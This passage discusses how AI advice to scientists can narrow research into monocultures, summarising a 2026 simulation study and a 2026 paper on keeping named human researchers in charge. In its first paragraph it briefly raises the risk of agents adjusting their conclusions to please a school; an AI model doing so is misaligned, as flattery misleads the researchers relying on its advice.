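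The developer could also change the advice that AI gives to researchers. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulated research projects as sets of yes-or-no choices whose value often depended on other choices. Giving every team the same advice helped only when the problem split into fairly independent parts and teams relied on AI moderately. Otherwise, the teams converged too early on similar approaches. Picking at random among several good recommendations helped only under similar conditions, but fitting advice to each team's other choices helped under a wider range of conditions. This suggests giving rival schools agents that help each one develop its own programme, provided that the agents don't also adjust their conclusions to please it.

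*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) proposes that a named researcher should be responsible for each question pursued and have real authority to reject an AI's suggestions. It also cautions that the evidence of narrowing comes from current tools, and that more capable systems might counter it by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods. If one school already dominates, most of the named researchers will probably belong to it, so the developer would need to give some of that authority to people from other schools.
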